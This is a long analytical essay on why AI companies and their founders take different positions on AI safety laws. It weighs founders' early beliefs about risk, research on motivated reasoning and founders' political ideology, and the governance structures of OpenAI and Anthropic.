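In January, Amodei nevertheless asked only for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He wrote that regulation often backfires and that it burdens companies that doubt the danger and might be right. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was calling for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

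He said he had been cautious earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort while the policy missed some of the largest risks. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy, and he says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. He counts SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, although its policy chief had criticised RAISE in 2025.

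This account fits Anthropic's conduct, but Amodei gave it afterwards, and a founder can always excuse his opposition to a bill by calling it badly designed. The account would be more convincing if he had said in advance what evidence would change his mind, as he partly did in January when he wrote that strong evidence of danger would justify stronger rules. In June he pointed to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence that the danger had arrived. But a model that powerful was also good for Anthropic's business, so the company's reasons to fear AI and its ability to afford strict rules probably grew together.

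Altman has made a similar argument for common rules. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post, he and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international authority to inspect the most advanced AI projects. They thought stopping such projects altogether would be difficult and risky, since the technology was getting cheaper and more people were working on it. Hassabis told the Guardian later that year that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he declined to give a probability of catastrophe but said it was more than zero and probably not negligible.

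Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks these fears rest on a mistake. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Animals evolved a drive to survive and compete, they said, but a machine would not have one unless somebody built it in. LeCun has favoured regulating the uses of AI but not research, which makes sense if the research is harmless. In 2023 he accused his competitors Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, a natural explanation for their warnings if he thinks the danger is imaginary.

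Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a 2017 Facebook broadcast that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were being irresponsible. By July 2025 he was more cautious, though he still did not predict a catastrophe. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published openly.

### What they said before they had AI companies

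A chief executive's warning is weak evidence that he fears a catastrophe, because he might only want his company to look responsible. If he gave the same warning years earlier, when he had no AI company to promote, a commercial motive is much less likely.

Altman has the most explicit early record of concern about AI risk. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post of February 2015, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second part, a few weeks later, he called on governments to regulate the development of such AI. He was then running Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

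In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI project. He argued that nobody could stop the technology and that "someone other than Google" should build it first, and he said the project would support all regulation. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence of Altman's beliefs than a speech because he did not write it for the public. But Musk was a possible backer who was known to want AI regulated, so Altman may have mentioned regulation to win his support.

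Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, and suggested that governments should oversee it. He had not yet helped to found OpenAI, and he started xAI nine years later. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said on the online forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. DeepMind was then a year old, and Google did not buy it until 2014.

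In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is good evidence that he took safety seriously before he could profit from it, but weaker evidence that he expected a catastrophe. It is about practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, and it gives no probability of human extinction. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the remedies in Amodei's later essay more interesting than its warnings, which he had been giving for years.

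The two doubters have no comparable record. LeCun was already working for Facebook, which he joined in 2013, when he wrote about the Terminator, and Zuckerberg owned much of the company. It would be unfair to question Amodei's fears because he runs an AI company without also questioning LeCun's and Zuckerberg's doubts because of their ties to Facebook. In Zuckerberg's favour, nobody in 2017 was proposing a law like SB 1047 that would have threatened Facebook.

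The companies whose founders had worried about AI for longest took opposite sides on SB 1047, so early beliefs did not determine companies' positions. Google's opposition is easy to explain, because Hassabis and Legg run one division of a much larger company. OpenAI's is harder to explain, because Altman had called for regulation before OpenAI existed, although his position, like Musk's, has since changed. Founders' beliefs about risk therefore explain the difference between Anthropic and Meta much better than the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

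### Whether interest produces the belief

An executive's beliefs about AI risk may themselves be the product of motivated reasoning. Researchers have tested how easily this happens by randomly assigning people to a side. If the two sides then disagree about the facts, the assignment must have caused the disagreement, because nobody chose their side.

In one series of experiments, pairs of students acted as the two parties in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each could earn a reward for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. They then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in the earlier experiments guessed, on average, almost twice as high as defendants. Pairs whose guesses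 were further apart were less likely to settle.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version of the experiment that helps show when the bias begins. Half the students learned which side they were on before they read the evidence, and the others only after they had read it all and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their sides from the start disagreed more and settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that people evaluate evidence selectively once they have a side. This is another reason to give weight to what founders wrote early, since they first considered the evidence before they had a company to defend.

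The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found fewer settlements when students knew their sides first. They considered the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

Debating competitions provide a more realistic test, because experienced debaters care about winning and the organisers assign their sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. Just before the debaters spoke, after 15 minutes to prepare, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. For a motion on free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement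 was about how many British people saw disadvantages in it.

Debaters on the two sides gave the same answers, on average, before they knew the motions. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points in the direction that helped their own arguments. They also differed by about 6 points on how likely each side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing case nor raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 clearly narrowed either gap. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much about which side had the better case.

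The debaters' choices between charities showed no clear bias before the debate, so taking a side did not change everything they thought. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. But being on one side for 15 minutes still affected the debaters' factual beliefs more than their political leanings did.

Legal training does not seem to prevent the bias either. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue an insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court. More than half of those arguing for the government predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the defendant. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

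Babcock and colleagues found that it helped to have some of their 98 business students list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling students about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) note in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that a later study of practising lawyers with real cases could not reproduce the benefit of listing weaknesses.

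Knowing about motivated reasoning therefore does not protect an AI executive from it. Amodei does list reasons why AI might be less dangerous than he fears, which resembles the exercise that worked for the business students. It would be harder for him to list the reasons why Anthropic should not build frontier models at all.

A bias of this size could change a founder's position on regulation. The debaters' 7-point gap puts each side about 3.5 points from neutral. In the invented example above, a founder opposes the law if he thinks each rushing firm adds 1 point of risk and supports it if he thinks each adds 2. The comparison is rough because the debaters were judging ordinary facts and had held their side for only a few minutes, whereas an executive may have held his for ten years and have a fortune depending on it.

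### Which belief would be convenient

An AI executive's interests could push his beliefs about risk in either direction, whereas it is obvious what a plaintiff in a lawsuit would like to believe. An executive who decides the danger is small can release models quickly, oppose expensive rules and think well of himself. Zuckerberg's and LeCun's doubts about the danger were convenient for Meta, which published its models' weights.

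An executive can also believe that AI is very dangerous but that his own company must lead its development, because somebody worse otherwise would. He then has a moral reason to do what is also profitable. Altman made this argument in his 2015 email, and Anthropic's defenders usually make it too. Quartz called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly while helping to lead the race.

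The most convenient risk estimate for such a founder would be somewhere in the middle, since a negligible risk would make his company's caution pointless and near-certain disaster would mean he should stop. Amodei holds that the danger is serious but that humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. This is roughly what a biased founder in his position would conclude, but it doesn't show that he is biased, because many people with no stake in an AI company might conclude the same from the same evidence.

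Executives also spend much of their time arguing for their companies to investors, customers and recruits. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, a 2010 paper, describes a similar problem for auditors. An auditor who has just told a client how much she can help it succeed will think of those arguments when she has to judge whether the client is likely to survive. Similarly, a founder who has just told investors that his company is the safe one may find it harder to judge whether that is true.

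### Who founds and joins which company

The experiments assigned sides at random, but people choose whether to work at Anthropic or Meta. Spamann notes the same problem with evidence about practising lawyers, who are optimistic about their own cases but may have chosen clients they already agreed with. People who fear AI are more likely to start or join a company that promises to be careful, so its staff will be more worried than other researchers even if working there changes nobody's mind.

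Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers fear a catastrophe, and a new company that emphasises safety recruits 10% of them and 1% of the other 800. Of its 28 employees, 20 (about 71%) fear a catastrophe, compared with 20% of the profession. The employees' opinions helped determine where they worked, so a survey of the company alone would not establish that it had persuaded them, or that so many experts could hardly be wrong.

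Widespread fear of AI at Anthropic does not show that the company's interests produced it, since people may have joined because they were already afraid. This weakens the charge of motivated reasoning, but it also makes the fear less likely to be corrected. People who joined because they agreed with each other have fewer colleagues to tell them they are wrong, and the same is true of a company full of sceptics.

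Competition for money and staff may also favour founders who believe what they say. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored higher when they privately agreed with the side they had been assigned. If investors and recruits respond to conviction as debate judges do, the founders who succeed will tend to be sincere, whether or not their beliefs are correct.

The decision to found a company also selects for certain beliefs about risk. In the invented example, anyone who thinks each rushing firm adds more than 10 percentage points of risk will refuse to race, and so is unlikely to be running a frontier company. Those who do run one will either see little danger or see enough to want a law but not enough to stop without it. This helps explain why the AI executives who warn of catastrophe are also building the technology.

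## The case for political ideology

An executive may oppose AI rules without having a view of AI, because he distrusts government intervention in markets. If most technology executives think this way, that would explain why so much of the industry opposes safety bills. The best evidence that they do is a 2017 survey of founders, conducted before any legislature was debating rules for frontier models.

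### The same fear, opposite laws

Ideology and risk belief affect a person's opinion of a law in different ways. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the law, *e* the share of that risk the law would remove, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of the law in delays, paperwork and mistakes. A person should support the law if

*e* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Risk belief is mostly about *p*, while ideology gives people their expectations about *e* and *C* before they have read the bill.

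Suppose two founders both put *p* at 10% and *L* at 1,000. One trusts regulators. She expects the law to remove 30% of the risk at a cost of 10, so the benefit is 30 and she supports it. The other thinks agencies tend to regulate the wrong things and rarely correct themselves. He expects the law to remove 5% of the risk at a cost of 20, so the benefit is only 5 and he opposes it. She would support the law at any *p* above 3.3%, but he would support it only if *p* were above 40%.

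Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has views somewhat like the second founder's. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, but he feared giving too much power to whoever was in charge of preventing it. He preferred to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves.

Ideology and beliefs about risk are harder to separate in real people than in the formula. Someone who dislikes regulation has a motive to doubt any danger that would justify it, and may then sincerely give those doubts as the reason for opposing a law.

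### What technology founders want from government

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They contacted 4,245 people in February 2017, received 691 replies, and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents. Most of these people were millionaires. The researchers put the same questions to 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public.

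The founders were mostly Democrats, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Most supported redistribution, with 83% in favour of higher taxes on incomes above $1 million and 82% in favour of universal healthcare even if it raised taxes. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. Across all the questions on regulation, their answers were closest to those of Republican donors.

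The survey also asked people to choose between four combinations of regulation and redistribution.

| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes** | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| **Tax the wealthy, but don't regulate tightly** | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| **Regulate tightly, but don't tax the wealthy** | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
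| **Do neither** | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Few of the founders were libertarians. Only 23.5% said they would like a society whose government provided nothing but defence and police, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors. The founders' support for higher taxes counts against the idea that they just wanted to keep their money. A founder might reasonably fear regulation more than taxes, though, because regulation can stop his company from succeeding, while he pays the higher taxes only if it succeeds.

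### Uber and the florists

Founders who defend Uber may believe in free markets, or they may be standing up for their own industry. To find out which, Broockman and colleagues asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays.

Florists raise prices the same way Uber does, but they are not part of the technology industry. Among the founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. If the founders had been defending their industry, we would expect fewer of them to approve of the florists' pricing than of Uber's. Most of the public disagreed with the founders about the florists, with 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans calling their price rises unfair.

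The result shows that principle was enough to produce the founders' answers, but it doesn't rule out some influence from self-interest. Because 96% of founders already approve of the florists, self-interest can add at most 4 points to Uber's figure. Founders also sell things themselves, so they have an interest in letting any business set its own prices.

Another experiment varied the wording of the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good." On a scale from 1 to 4, founders' average agreement was 2.61. It was 0.28 higher when the statement was about the technology industry and 0.50 lower when it was about finance. The gap of 0.78 was the same among Democratic donors, who had no special stake in technology, so self-interest may not explain the founders' answers.

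The researchers then asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six areas. Three were technologies (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three were not (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). They scored opposition from 0 to 1 and compared founders with Democratic donors and voters:

opposition = 0.200 + 0.083 × founder + 0.053 × technology + 0.012 × founder × technology

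Here "founder" is 1 for a founder and 0 for anyone else, and "technology" is 1 for the three technologies. Founders were 0.083 more opposed than Democrats to regulating industries other than their own. If self-interest explained their views, that difference should be larger when the question was about technology. The last term measures the increase, which was only 0.012 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the standard error is 0.016, so the true increase could be as high as about 0.04, or half the general difference. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis and added it at a reviewer's suggestion.

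The same equation shows that founders were less hostile to regulation than the headline results suggest. Their average opposition is 0.283 for the other industries and 0.348 for technology. A score of 0.5 means leaving regulation as it was, so founders asked for more regulation in these areas more often than they asked for less. They also leaned towards disagreeing that regulation of banks or drug companies does more harm than good.

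Broockman and colleagues also surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders of American technology companies. Among computer science students, 57% chose taxing the wealthy without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. Most of the computer science students had no company to protect yet, though they may have been thinking of their future careers. These students had no special dislike of trade unions, so the founders may have acquired theirs as employers. In an interview for Gelfand's *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (2020), Broockman said he was sure that self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views.

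None of these questions was about catastrophic risk. A founder can oppose a rule on florists' prices, where a mistake makes flowers scarce on Mother's Day, and still want outside tests for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The typical respondent ran a company with about 100 employees. The leaders of the five frontier firms are unusual even among founders, and several were worried about AI long before they ran AI companies.

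### The techno-optimist argument

Gregory Ferenstein, the journalist who helped to run the survey, thinks the founders' politics make sense once we know how optimistic they are. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics*, he reports that 80% would put economic growth ahead of policies that increased equality but slowed growth. They expect new technology to raise everybody's living standards, as it did when mobile phones stopped being a luxury. They therefore want government to pay for research and education but not to restrict what companies do with the results. (Google and Facebook both give money to Brookings.)

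Marc Andreessen turned this optimism into an argument against AI regulation in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He argues that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, most growth has to come from technology. He believes technology develops best in free markets, because no central planner can know as much as all the buyers and sellers together. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else.

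Andreessen thinks AI will help to solve almost every other problem, including car crashes and pandemics, so people will die if we slow it down. He considers the precautionary principle, which holds that we should restrain a new technology until we know it is safe, an enemy of progress. His main example is nuclear power. He says precaution stopped societies from building this clean source of energy on a large scale, so they burned fossil fuels instead. People blame regulators for accidents but not for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented.

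This is a good argument against many regulations, but a much weaker one against a law that would prevent extinction. Suppose a law delayed AI by a year and a million people died because of the delay. With about 8 billion people alive, the law would still save more lives than were lost, in expectation, if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than one in 8,000. A techno-optimist therefore has to argue either that the risk is tiny or that the law would not reduce it.

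Andreessen has argued that the danger from AI is tiny. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay, he wrote that AI is not alive and has no motive to kill anyone. He also applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which people who profit from a rule and people who believe in it both support it, to those who call for AI rules. Since he sees little danger, distrusts regulation and invests in companies that the rules might burden, we cannot tell from his opposition which of these reasons matters most.

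The argument that laws would not reduce the risk is stronger, because even someone as worried as Amodei could accept it. A badly designed law might drive research to countries with fewer safeguards, or give a few officials and companies control of the technology. But these are claims about particular laws, and a general distrust of government is only a reason to examine them carefully.

Andreessen supported Clinton in 2016 and Donald Trump in 2024, and he attributed the change partly to the Biden administration's treatment of AI and cryptocurrency. This suggests that he cares more about regulation than about party. But Andreessen Horowitz had invested heavily in cryptocurrency, so the change also fit the firm's interests.

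### From an executive's politics to a company's

Ideology can explain a company's stance only if its leaders' opinions affect what the company does. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) studied this question by following about 500 senior managers who moved between companies in a sample of about 600 large American firms. After accounting for the year and each company's usual behaviour and finances, they checked whether the remaining differences followed managers from job to job. Including the managers raised the share of variation their model explained by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for borrowing.

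Later research makes even these effects doubtful. If chief executives impose their own styles, a company's policies should change unusually often after one leaves for reasons unconnected with the business. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found no such pattern. Policies did change a lot after other departures, perhaps because the board already wanted a new direction. In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the original analysis and got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, and these invented careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones. The method may therefore detect personal styles that don't exist.

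Those papers are about finance, but other researchers have studied politics directly. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) measured the ideology of 249 chief executives by their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. Donations are a reasonable measure because they correlate with the party executives say they support, as *Corporate Policies of Republican Managers* found. Companies with liberal chief executives made more progress on corporate social responsibility (voluntary efforts to benefit society), and the difference was greater when the chief executive had more power. Conservatives were more likely to cut such efforts when profits fell, and a passage from the paper in Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013) calls them "fair weather supporters".

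*The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) found a similar pattern among 751 chief executives, though some other researchers have found no link. Boards might choose liberal executives because the company is already committed to social responsibility. An executive who supports voluntary social programs does not necessarily want the government to require them.

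Research on lobbying bears more directly on regulatory stances. Tulane University's *Research shows CEO political ideology alignment influences lobbying strategy* (2022) describes a study of more than 4,100 listed companies between 1998 and 2018 that linked a company's lobbying to whether its chief executive's politics matched those of the party in power. An AI firm might therefore change how it lobbies after an election even if its leaders' opinions stay the same.

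If powerful executives have more influence, ideology should matter more at AI firms than at most large companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and nobody at xAI can easily overrule Musk. Employees' politics may also affect a firm's stance. *Red, blue, and purple firms* found that employees' political donations at large American companies predicted progress on social responsibility, and that the link was stronger at companies that depend heavily on skilled staff, as AI firms do.

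### What political donations reveal

Executives' personal donations indicate their ideology better than their companies' donations do. In *Avenues of influence*, Bonica (2016) studied 4,493 chief executives and directors of America's 500 largest companies, 3,736 of whom had donated to political campaigns. He compared their donations with those of corporate political action committees, the funds through which companies support candidates.

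Bonica tested two explanations of which candidates receive political donations. In the ideological model, donors prefer candidates whose politics are close to their own. In the investor model, they prefer candidates who are likely to be useful, such as incumbents and members of the majority party. He applied both models to donors who had made at least 25 federal contributions between 2004 and 2012.

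| | Ideological model fits better | Investor model fits better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executives and directors** | 397 | 27 | 366 |
| **Corporate committees** | 111 | 680 | 402 |

Executives also gave more to their preferred party when it was out of power. Republicans received less than half of executives' donations while Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency, but 91% in 2010, when Democrats controlled both. Corporate committees, by contrast, gave 65% of their money to Republicans in 2005–06, then split it about equally between the parties after Democrats won Congress.

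Executives may still give partly for their companies' benefit. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* reports the economist Edoardo Teso's finding that companies that lobby actively are also the ones whose leaders donate. He considers this consistent with leaders seeking access to politicians.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became one of the AI industry's largest political donors in 2025. At the end of that year, he wrote that he and his wife had begun donating to support policies that advance American innovation and to improve dialogue between government and technology companies. He later told Wired that the donations served OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. These reasons concern AI and American technology rather than regulation in general, so they are weak evidence of ideology.

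The timing of Brockman's donations also doesn't show whether he gave out of political belief or business interest. He gave to a fund that supported President Trump while Trump was in office and making decisions about AI. This is more like the giving of corporate committees than that of most executives Bonica studied. But someone who sincerely agreed with the administration's AI policy would also have had reason to give then.

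### Ideology as the default, risk belief as the exception

The two explanations could be combined. Most AI firms would then oppose safety bills because most technology leaders distrust regulation, and the exceptions would be firms whose leaders fear a catastrophe enough to overcome that distrust. In terms of the formula above, all the founders would have high thresholds, and only a few would see enough risk to pass them.

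Amodei's conduct fits this account, since he was wary of strict rules until he thought the evidence of danger was strong. Musk's fits it in part. In 2025 he ran the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, which tried to cut regulation in many industries, yet he had been calling for AI oversight since 2014 and supported SB 1047. But his dislike of regulation does not explain why xAI later fought state AI laws in court, because he already disliked regulation when he supported SB 1047.

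An exception might also have nothing to do with fear of AI. In the 2017 survey, 20.7% of founders wanted the government to regulate business tightly. If the leaders of the five frontier firms were a random sample of such founders, the probability that at least one of them wanted tight regulation would be

1 − 0.793⁵ ≈ 0.69

One firm in favour of regulation is therefore about what we should expect from ordinary political differences. Sacks has similarly described Anthropic's work on state laws as part of a left-wing agenda. Amodei's stated wariness of regulation counts against this explanation. Voting for Democrats is also weak evidence that a founder favours regulation, since most of the founders who opposed tight regulation in 2017 voted for Democrats too.

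Ideology is also a doubtful explanation of the default. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while supporting federal bills on access to computing and AI education, much as the typical founder in the survey wanted public spending without tight regulation. Altman similarly wrote in July 2025 that he believed in "techno-capitalism", in which people make a lot of money and society then shares the wealth widely. But a company that sells AI gains from public spending on computing and education and loses from restrictions, so OpenAI's interests predict the same positions.

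A general dislike of regulation poorly explains the positions taken by Meta's leaders. In 2019, Zuckerberg publicly asked governments for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. LeCun wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI, but not research. Both men distinguished between rules, as people do when they judge each rule either on its merits or by its effect on their company.

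Someone who dislikes regulation on principle should oppose even rules that would hurt their firm's competitors, while a firm that cares only about profit should welcome such rules. As an account that combines both motives predicts, OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, while Anthropic, whose leaders had expressed the most fear of such models, did not. But signing a letter requires very little of a firm, and OpenAI and Google had both published open-weight models of their own.

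## The case for corporate missions and control structures

A company loses an executive's beliefs and politics when he leaves, but its written mission stays until somebody changes it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have missions about benefiting humanity and let people other than ordinary shareholders choose most or all of the board. If these missions and control structures influence lobbying, a company's stance on regulation should stay the same after its founders leave or its market position changes.

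### How a mission could influence lobbying

Suppose a bill would cost a company $100 million a year and make a disaster less likely. Directors of an ordinary company may support it if they can argue that it will help shareholders in the long run, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the industry. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also count the benefit to everybody else. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and the purpose named in its charter. The law does not set how much weight each one gets, so directors may support the bill but are rarely required to.

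The duty is also hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The public cannot sue, although the mission is for its benefit. A court will uphold the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

Control of the board probably matters more than the duty, because directors choose the chief executive. A company can also adopt internal rules, such as one that bars its lobbyists from opposing a safety measure it follows voluntarily. Employees who joined because of the mission can quote it to their managers, who have a reason to listen if those employees are hard to replace.

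A stance on regulation that survives a change of chief executive does not prove that the mission preserved it. A board that takes the mission seriously will look for a successor who believes in it. The mission would then have preserved the stance through the new leader's beliefs, and an outsider could not distinguish its effect from that of the beliefs alone.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2025 restructuring

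OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a careful, like-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.

The board tested that control in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, who it said had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the staff without him. The employees, many of whom owned shares they hoped to sell, sided with Altman, though they might have been expected to defend the directors who guarded the mission.

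OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that a committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release.

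Those terms are stricter than the general duty to balance interests, but it is unclear whether a position on a safety bill counts as a question of safety. The two boards also had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring, and the Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. A law that reduced OpenAI's profits would leave the Foundation with less money for its charitable work.

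OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, more than a year before the restructuring, so the nonprofit's loss of power cannot explain that position. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised the company's opposition, but the company did not change its position. In May 2023 Altman had asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models, yet by June 2026 he was telling senators that developers should not need approval. OpenAI had the same chief executive and much the same mission throughout, so the mission did not prevent this change in position.

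### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. Its charter states that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would gain the power to choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they do not profit when the company does.

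The origins of Anthropic's trust make mission and belief hard to separate. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped draft the trust, explains that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful. The founders therefore wrote their beliefs into the company's structure while they were still running it.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must file before such a sale, sets out five classes of shares.

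| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, and the founders' own stakes | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| **F** (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including board seats the trust does not fill | No |
| **T** (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board | No |
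| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust therefore elects most directors, while the founders have the deciding vote on nearly everything else. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before, and that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have been in the holding company for 90 days, which would require five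 to leave, but the trust's power has no end date.

The founders hold a much larger share of Anthropic's votes than of its equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, and a charitable fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That implies there are roughly 17 billion shares and the seven founders own about 10% of them. If they supported a strict law that reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, they would together lose about $1 billion and other shareholders would lose about $9 billion. Once they had given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to do, they would lose only about $200 million.

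This protection from shareholders makes it easier for the founders to follow the mission at the company's expense, but also to follow their politics or make a mistake. It allows leaders to take positions that hurt the company without giving them a reason to do so. Zuckerberg has similar protection at Meta, which has no comparable mission and opposed SB 1047.

A better test of the mission would come after the founders have gone, when their special share would no longer exist but the trust would still choose most of the board. If Anthropic then kept asking for strict rules under a chief executive the founders had not picked, the mission would explain this better than the founders' personal beliefs.

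### What Anthropic told investors

A company that lobbies for rules on itself has to explain this to people buying its shares. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Axios, quoted in *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026), took this to refer to the Trump administration and reported that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour.

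Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. One is that a catastrophic accident could exceed what any insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover. An investor who took that risk seriously might welcome rules that made an accident less likely, so support for regulation need not conflict with shareholders' interests.

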